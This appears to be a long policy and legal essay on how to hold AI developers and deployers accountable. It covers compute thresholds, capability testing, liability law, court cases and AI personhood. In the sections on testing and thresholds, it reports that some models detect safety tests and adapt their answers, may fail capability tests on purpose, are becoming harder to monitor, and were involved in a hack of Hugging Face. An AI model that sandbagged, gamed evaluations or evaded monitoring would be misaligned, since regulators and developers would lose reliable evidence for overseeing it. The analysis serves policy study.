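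The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, but the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it is just as capable, considering evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. SB 53 is simpler and more rigid, because its definition of a frontier model neither exempts any model above its threshold nor includes any below it.

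SB 53 creates most of the relationship that Bovens calls accountability. The company gives an account in its reports, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, and violations can lead to civil penalties. But the law is about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so it would not help the injured patient. If the claims agent's developer built it on another company's model, only that other company could owe these duties.

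### Why legislators chose a number known in advance

Liability after a harm comes too late to create a duty to assess a model's dangers before release. Developers can usually tell early whether a compute threshold will apply, because they have to budget for training compute. SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

California's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year. Its review must consider whether developers can work out before training or deployment if the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations are a good summary of the case for compute. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, few of which can afford computation on this scale.

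Duties that apply above a compute threshold resemble the special licence that many countries require for driving a lorry above a certain weight. Weight is only a rough measure of danger, but heavy lorries are harder to stop, and anyone can weigh one before it leaves the depot. The licence rule works because the relation between weight and stopping distance hardly changes from year to year, whereas the relation between compute and capability changes quickly.

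### Capable models below the threshold

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53, partly because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He then convened a working group on frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts in its analysis of SB 53. SB 53, the law that followed, still defined frontier models by compute.

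Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since supplied the strongest evidence for Newsom's worry. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. Compute would still matter a great deal, because companies also need it for experiments and generating training data.

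SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it is rewarded for good answers or for completing tasks. If Anthropic's figure covered only pretraining, its models might still exceed the legal threshold. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably do not count as frontier models in California. The AI Act's recitals also count the generation of synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention, so the same model can have a higher total under the AI Act.

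SB 53 may still cover Anthropic as a company. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one. But SB 53 ties its main duties to a developer's frontier models, so Anthropic would have to publish a report on the model above the threshold but not on a capable model below it. Anthropic could publish the second report voluntarily, but the state could not penalise it for stopping.

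The disclosure also casts doubt on how well outsiders can verify compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI companies usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. A regulator with access to a company's records could verify them more reliably, but would first need a reason to ask for those records.

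McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

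A lower threshold might not have been enough. Under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So if a model trained with well over 10^26 operations hacked another company, its developer might still not have to report it.

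### Pretraining loss as a substitute for compute

Another number available before release is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until the companies had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These commitments would be voluntary, but a legislature could also use pretraining loss to trigger duties.

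Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, but it leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table shows figures for four older OpenAI models, as reported by 机器之心 from Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
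| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that imposed extra duties on models with a loss below 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, the most capable of the four models. Loss was also a poor guide to capability across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost identical losses while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit on loss. They could make a model's loss look worse by changing pretraining details, without making the finished product any worse. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost developers almost nothing. To look weaker on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, which auditors might discover. Compute is also an awkward trigger by this standard, because a company that gets the same capability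 from fewer operations saves money and also moves away from the threshold, even if it isn't trying to avoid regulation.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one gives rewards can teach a model to misbehave to get high scores. OpenAI worries more that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this risk is real but considers the risk from reinforcement learning greater. Their disagreement matters for any law that bases duties on a measured property of a model, because companies will change how they train models in response to whatever is measured.

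### Testing what the model does

Legislators could avoid these proxies by making duties depend on tests of the finished model. Evaluators would give it tasks in biology or hacking, for example, and the developer would have greater duties if the model scored above a certain level. Such tests take time and are becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the research organisation METR's finding that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

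Models can also detect when they are being tested, and OpenAI says its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, which is a particular problem for alignment evaluations. These check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

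A model can suspect that it is being tested without being sure, and the suspicion may not improve its behaviour. Frequent suspicion also does not show that the model can tell tests from real work. If a model suspects a test during 90 of 100 tests and 85 of 100 real jobs, only 51% of its suspicions are correct, barely better than chance. If it suspects a test during only five of the real jobs, 95% are correct. A model that accurate could behave well for evaluators and differently for customers. A model that suspects a test nearly all the time may behave much the same in both settings, at least while it keeps suspecting.

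If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in an alignment evaluation is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour remains informative, although a model might misbehave because it takes the scenario for a game. Suspicion affects capability tests less, because a model that completes a difficult hacking task can do it, whatever it suspected. But a model that fails may have failed deliberately, so low scores alone cannot establish that its developer should have lighter duties. This could matter under the AI Act, since a provider might cite low scores to argue that its model is an exception.

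Anthropic's automated audits of four Claude models, reported by 机器之心, illustrate the difficulty. The models went through the later stages of training together. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that models with stronger pretraining are easier to align, but he acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good score.

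People at Volkswagen designed software to detect emissions tests. A model may similarly learn to recognise safety tests, but without anyone intending it to. A regulator could then have a misleading test result but nobody to punish for cheating. The regulator could still ask the developer what it knew about the model's ability to recognise tests when it reported the result.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic by fixing details that could show a model that it is being tested, such as inconsistent data or implausible responses from tools (AIAIAI.FYI). OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, which could reveal behaviour that staged tests miss. A second AI model often does the monitoring by reading an agent's actions and written reasoning. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute,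 reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A duty that depended on behaviour in real use would therefore have measurement problems too.

### Attaching duties to the company

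In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose attaching duties to the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than to models that cross a threshold. A company might qualify by spending, for example, a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. Regulators would then look at how it manages risk across all its work.

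One advantage of basing duties on a company's size is that size usually changes more slowly than the best way to train a model. Another is that many dangers come from how a company behaves, whatever the properties of its models. It might protect its models poorly against theft, ignore its safety staff, or let an unreleased model do research with little supervision. Unreleased models matter because they can be well ahead of public ones. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

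Entity-based regulation is closer to human-centred principles because regulators judge an organisation's conduct. But they still need a measure to decide which organisations to regulate, and that measure can fail too. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers or by modifying one whose weights anyone can download. If better algorithms keep reducing the cost of a given capability, a spending threshold will become outdated much as a compute threshold does. A large company may also spend billions on AI that poses little catastrophic risk, such as software that recommends films. A company might also split itself up to stay below the threshold, though SB 53 makes this harder by counting the revenue of affiliates.

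The choice of financial measure also affects which duties a developer has. SB 53 uses revenue, while Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using research spending. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 10^27 operations and have nothing to sell yet. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework.

SB 53 imposes its full set of duties only on companies that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. This protects small companies and companies without frontier models, but a rich company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would not even be a frontier developer. If passing either test were enough, the law would cover that company, along with every large business that had trained any general-purpose model.

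A bill introduced in California in December 2026, SB 27, also combines the two kinds of test but gives the company more weight. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. It would cap the share of compute that these companies may devote to that research and make them wait before using a new frontier model to automate their research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. A single model could bring a company within the law, and the cap would then apply to all its frontier research, which would avoid much of the difficulty that SB 53 has with capable models just below its threshold.

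### Thresholds as filters

A defender of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections and reply that a threshold only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not determine which ones are dangerous, and that it can do this early and with little effort. A false alarm means some testing and paperwork for a developer, while a miss could mean that nobody examines a dangerous model. This is a reason to set the threshold low and let developers show that a particular model is harmless, as the AI Act does. This approach works less well if the developers' evidence comes from tests that the model can distinguish from ordinary use.

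Compute thresholds also need revision. Anthropic described 10^26 training operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. If he is right, the recommendation is hard to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors.

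A single revision would soon be out of date. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and would fall below the new threshold soon afterwards. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to act on. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

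Kaplan proposes using several measurements instead of one, keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and also tracking capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, including to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. These evaluators could notice when a company's measurements no longer matched what its models could do.

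Legislators would still have to decide whether a threshold should follow the most advanced models or a given level of danger. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier. But if a model is dangerous enough to regulate in 2026, an equally capable one will probably be about as dangerous in 2029, unless defences have improved, and many more companies may be able to train it by then. A definition that follows the frontier would eventually exclude that model. To keep covering it, legislators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which would bring in more of the smaller companies that California wanted to spare each year. The legislature recognised in SB 53 that models from such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left the matter to future legislation.

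## What the law judges: a person's fault, a product's defect or the system itself

Reporting duties like those in SB 53 would not compensate the patient who went without treatment. He would have to sue, mostly under kinds of law much older than AI. In a negligence claim, a court judges the conduct of a person or company, while in a product liability claim it judges the product. Both approaches to AI accountability therefore already exist in law. Some people want to add a third by making the AI system a legal person, so that the patient could sue it directly.

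### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim in the United States generally has five elements, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. To win against the insurer, the patient would have to prove that:

- the insurer owed him a duty of care;
- it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care;
- he would not have been injured but for the breach;
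- the injury was closely enough connected to the breach, for example because harm of this kind was foreseeable;
- he suffered damage.

A quota that leaves 48 seconds per claim is good evidence of a breach. Causation is harder to prove, because the employee might have missed this error even with more time. Suppose again that she misses four in five wrong denials at 48 seconds and one in five at eight minutes, and that more time never makes her miss an error she would have caught in a hurry. Of every 80 errors she misses at 48 seconds, she would have caught 60 with eight minutes, so there is a 75% chance that more time would have saved this patient's treatment. That could be enough, because civil courts in common-law countries usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. But the patient would need the insurer's records to find such figures.

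In a product liability claim against the developer, he would have to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone at the developer was careless.

| | Negligence claim against the insurer | Product claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the court judges | Whether the insurer took reasonable care | Whether the agent was as safe as people may expect |
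| Useful evidence | The quota, staffing decisions, what managers knew | Error rates, design, instructions for use |
| A possible defence | A careful insurer would have done the same | The agent was safe enough when used as expected |
| A defence that fails | The agent made the decision | We developed the agent carefully |

Fault claims and defect claims also overlap. A court must know how often the agent errs before deciding how much review was reasonable, and it must decide what people are entitled to expect of the agent before finding it defective.

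### Who is to blame and who must pay

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who has to compensate the victim. The paper argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer follows from the other.

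To blame the insurer's manager, a forum would need to know what he had heard about the error rate and whether he had the budget for a second reviewer. But it might be able to make the insurer pay knowing only that the employee was careless at work, because the doctrine of vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employee's entire share of responsibility. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant liable for all the damages.

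The distinction also limits how far a system's opacity can serve as an excuse. Nobody may ever learn why the neural network refused this patient's claim, but that has little bearing on whether the manager set a reckless quota. The missing explanation is a bigger obstacle to proving that the product was defective, but tests showing that one in twenty of the agent's denials is wrong might establish a defect without it.

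Evidence about blame can be hard to get for reasons unrelated to neural networks. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict, as Killoran and Park (2026) recount in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*. The families alleged that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew it was wrong 90% of the time but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says it used the tool only as a clinical guide, never to decide coverage.

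For years UnitedHealth fought to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026, according to Oxford AI Ethics' *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a federal court ordered it to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and information about how its internal AI review board worked. Most of this is evidence about people. If UnitedHealth is right that the algorithm only guided its staff, these documents matter more, because they may show how free the staff were to disagree with the algorithm.

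### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law with AI in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while rules from 1985 continue to govern older ones. The directive expressly counts software as a product, which the old rules left unclear.

The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, add that it makes no difference whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. They also treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so the developer of the claims agent would be one. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, and the developer might argue that its agent's recommendation to the insurer was only information. The patient seems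 to have the better argument, since the recitals give AI systems as an example of software that can cause damage when it runs, but courts will have to settle the point.

Volunteers who publish free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt. If a company builds their code into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code.

**The test of defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. They apply the expectations of the public at large, so it would not matter that this insurer accepted one error in twenty. The developer could not escape liability just by disclosing the error rate, because a warning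 does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. If a developer's customers typically assign one reviewer to 600 recommendations, the developer would therefore struggle to argue that its agent is safe provided someone reads every file.

The recitals also cover machines like Matthias's lifts, which change their behaviour after they leave the factory. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, even if nobody deserves blame.

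The directive does not set an acceptable error rate for software that recommends refusing medical treatment. A court might compare the agent with careful human reviewers or with competing software, but the agent is not defective merely because a better product exists.

**Proof.** Claimants usually know much less than manufacturers about how a product works. If the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. The court must presume that the agent was defective if:

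- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the agent breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example because it lacks logs that the law requires;
- the injury resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

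The presumption about missing logs resembles Cockburn's proposal to presume against a company that cannot produce evidence, but applies only where another law requires logs. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest that the AI Act does not treat software for managing claims as high-risk. If so, the Act's logging rule would not help this patient.

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the patient can sue the company that handled storage and shipping. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. These rules give the patient someone to sue in a European court.

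The insurer is not on the list, because it only used the agent. It could join the list by building an agent for its own use, or perhaps by substantially modifying the developer's agent, for instance by retraining it in a way that created a new danger to patients.

The employee's failure to catch the error does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, and a licence that excludes damages would not bind the patient. The developer therefore could not avoid paying compensation by using the employee as a moral crumple zone or by relying on the disclaimers that Nissenbaum considered a barrier to accountability. A court could still reduce the award if the patient was at fault, perhaps because he ignored an easy chance to appeal.

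**Which losses count.** The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. The injured patient suffered a kind of harm it covers. If the other 29 paid for their own treatment and recovered, they lost only money and would have to rely on their insurance contracts. The directive also would not help a group of patients just because the agent refused their claims more often than other people's.

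A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence would fail for an error rate that ordinary testing reveals. It might succeed if an agent did something that no known test could have revealed, which would bring Matthias's problem back. Courts will have to reconcile this defence with the recital on unexpected behaviour. The directive also lets member states abolish it in some circumstances.

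### The fault-based directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022. It covered fault-based claims and would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault caused what an AI system did. It could therefore have helped the patient sue the insurer, which the product liability directive largely doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The patient can still bring a negligence claim under national law, but without the help the proposal would have offered.

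The withdrawal divided the European Parliament in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

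Neither argument quite addresses the gap in the product liability directive, which leaves out purely financial harm and careless use of software that may not be defective. The directive already treats defective software much like a defective charger when it injures someone. The AI Act cannot replace liability rules, because it mainly aims to make companies reduce risks, and a fine paid to a regulator does not compensate a patient. A better argument for new rules is that the insurer chose the quota and the patient would have to prove the insurer's fault with little help. Opponents could better argue that national negligence law already applies and that the new product rules have had little time to work.

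### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It leaves the rest of liability law largely unchanged. Maggy Krell, the legislator behind it, said that AI had coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*.

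The insurer therefore could not tell a court that the system refused the patient's claim, which is what its call centre told him. But the patient would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. The section expressly allows defendants to use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to show that someone else was at fault.

A developer cannot argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This defence of foreseeability may let part of the forbidden argument back in. A court could separate the two arguments by considering what the defendant knew and ignoring how autonomous the agent was. As with Himmelreich's drone commander, much depends on how the court describes the harm. The insurer could easily have foreseen wrong denials in general, so it would have a stronger defence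 if the agent had done something unprecedented, such as altering patients' medical records.

A product claim against the developer would be harder in the United States than in the EU. No American jurisdiction has made companies strictly liable for AI products as a class, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) report in *Operational Agency* that American courts often refuse to treat software as a product, on the grounds that it supplies only "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations". The claims agent's work is close to that description, so a court might not treat it as a product either.

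In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a product claim against a chatbot company to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, separating the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that this will help much with purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in that case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with general-purpose AI, partly because victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice and cannot see how companies manage risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks the gaps in liability law are especially serious for model developers.

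### A chatbot and a search summary

A Canadian tribunal rejected the excuse two years before California banned it. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. A page on the airline's website contradicted this, and he did not get the refund.

McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary, explains that Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation by showing that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him wrong information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.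 Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) reports that the damages for negligent misrepresentation were $650.88.

McCarthy Tétrault regrets that the tribunal said so little about why Air Canada was negligent. The airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. It could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had not been careless even though the answer was wrong. Evidence about the system can therefore help a company defend against a negligence claim as well as help prove one. *Moffatt* establishes that a company is responsible for its chatbot, but a company might still win if it tested the chatbot thoroughly.

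In May 2026, the regional court in Munich went further and held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The overviews had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and shady business practices. German courts traditionally treat a search engine as an indirect participant in what other websites say, which makes it liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court held Google directly liable because an overview is a new text rather than a list of links, and because Google controls the system that writes it.

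The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, it also reasoned that treating overviews like ordinary search results would leave victims of AI-generated falsehoods without a remedy. It ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's response that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. This response does not address the court's finding that these claims appeared in none of the sources.

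The Munich ruling is an example of a system property that triggers a human duty. How much Google has to answer for depends on whether its software lists other people's statements or writes its own. Vetrugno concludes that companies must answer for what generative AI tells the public on their behalf. This goes further than the court, which issued only a preliminary injunction in a case about search. But other German courts have reached similar results, and the Federal Court of Justice may consider the issue on appeal from one of them.

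In the insurance case, the insurer's employee approves the refusal and it goes out in the insurer's name, so the patient hardly needs either ruling to attribute it to the insurer. He would need them more if the agent dealt with patients directly. If it wrongly told him that his policy excluded the treatment, and he went without because he believed it, his claim would closely resemble Moffatt's.

### Where jurors put the blame

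Even if courts and legislators refuse to treat an AI system as at fault, jurors may still blame it. In an experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each considered two of four invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted business data. They divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

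Three participants gave identical answers in the first round of a case about a leaked manuscript, but their answers differed in the second. The last column shows how much the victim would receive for a $100,000 loss if a court reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
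| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

Participant A gave the deployer all of the AI's share of the blame. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion, and Participant C moved blame towards the victim and the user. Under contributory negligence, which bars compensation for a victim who is even slightly at fault, the victim would receive nothing in any of these cases.

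In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call this blame leakage. The figure counts Participant B as well as Participant C, so it indicates unfairness only if the deployer should absorb all the blame for its AI, and the researchers do not commit to that position. After they allowed for proportional increases, 27% of the answers (26) still showed leakage. The respondents read short descriptions online and did not deliberate with anyone.

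California bars the insurer from blaming its agent, but this still does not ensure that the insurer takes the agent's share of the blame. If jurors shifted some of that share to the employee, the insurer would still be vicariously liable for it. But the patient would receive less in damages if they shifted it to him because he did not appeal. Legislators could prevent this by treating the agent like an employee and adding its share to the insurer's.

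### Making the AI system a legal person

Under current law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot hold rights or owe duties as a company can. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes, courts treat it like any other object that can cause harm, and examine the conduct of the people and companies involved with it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

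Mukherjee and Chang, who oppose legal personality for AI, describe several versions of it. One would treat an advanced AI system like a company with limited liability. The system would have to carry insurance to compensate victims, and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. Because legal personality is divisible, legislators could instead give an AI system a few rights and duties without treating it as a human being. The injured patient would then have an obvious defendant and not need to work out which of several companies was at fault.

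In ancient Rome, slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give a slave a fund called the *peculium* to do business with. If the slave had acted on the master's orders, creditors could recover the full debt from the master. For other business connected with the fund, they could recover only up to its value.

The Roman example also shows the risk of limiting compensation to the agent's fund. Suppose the insurer gives its agent a fund of $1 million and the agent's wrong denials cause $3 million in losses. The patients would recover a third of that, and the insurer would keep whatever it had saved by using one reviewer. If the insurer had to pay in full, it would have a reason to hire more reviewers.

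An AI system also has no assets of its own. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem, but someone else, such as the developer, would have to pay the premium. Legislators could require that party to buy the same insurance without making the system a person, just as many countries require car owners to insure their cars. Insurance is the useful part of this proposal, and personhood mainly adds a limit on what people owe.

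A court also cannot deter the agent by punishing it, at least if the agent does not care what happens to it. Supporters can reply that compensation does not require punishment. But the law still has to deter whoever sets the quota and chooses the agent's goals, and limited liability weakens that deterrence.

The comparison with companies is the best answer to the objection that legal personhood for AI would protect the people behind it from liability. Companies protect their shareholders in the same way, and most people accept this because it encourages investment. But a company has directors who can explain its decisions, and courts sometimes disregard a company that its owners set up to evade their obligations. Legislators could require an AI system with legal personhood to have human directors and file accounts. It would then differ little from a company that owns an AI system, which anyone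 can already set up.

The case for personhood is stronger when there is no owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical case in which people come to trust an AI system to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner is gone. If the system then changed for the worse, looking for a responsible human might be futile. But suing the system would help the victims only if it had money or insurance, and legislators could let them claim any money it had without making it a person. Maritime law similarly allows a claimant to sue a ship and have it sold.

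Pope Leo XIV also opposes giving machines rights or legal personality. In a speech on 30 October 2026 to a meeting organised by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, published in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, he said that machines are instruments and not persons, since they have no body or experience and do not know from within what responsibility means. He added that giving them such status risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity.

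His practical worry is a more persuasive legal argument than his point about experience, because companies are legal persons even though they have no inner life. A court can make the managers of the patient's insurer testify, even if the company, like other large companies, may seem faceless to him. Leo XIV also asked for independent oversight, clear mechanisms of responsibility and remedies for harm, which would do more for the patient than refusing to grant AI personhood. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against AI personhood.

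### Using the system as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way for courts to examine an AI system closely without making it a defendant. They call it operational agency. A court would consider three observable features of the system and use each as indirect evidence about the people behind it:

- **Goal-directedness**, or what the system pursues, stands in for intent.
- **Predictive processing**, or what it can anticipate, stands in for foresight.
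- **Safety architecture**, meaning its safeguards, stands in for the standard of care.

The court would then place these features in a causal graph of everyone involved and use it to divide culpability among developers, deployers, users and companies that modified the model. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction, because the court speaks of the system as if it had aims and foresight only to identify the human choices behind it. Legal personhood would instead be an opaque fiction, because the inquiry could stop at the machine without reaching those choices.

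In the insurance case, if the agent had been instructed to reduce spending on claims, that would be evidence of what the insurer wanted. If each recommendation came with an estimated chance of error, and the estimate for refusing this patient's claim was 40%, that would suggest that someone could have foreseen the error. If the developer had offered a setting that sent all such cases to a doctor, and the insurer had switched it off to save money, that would be evidence of carelessness.

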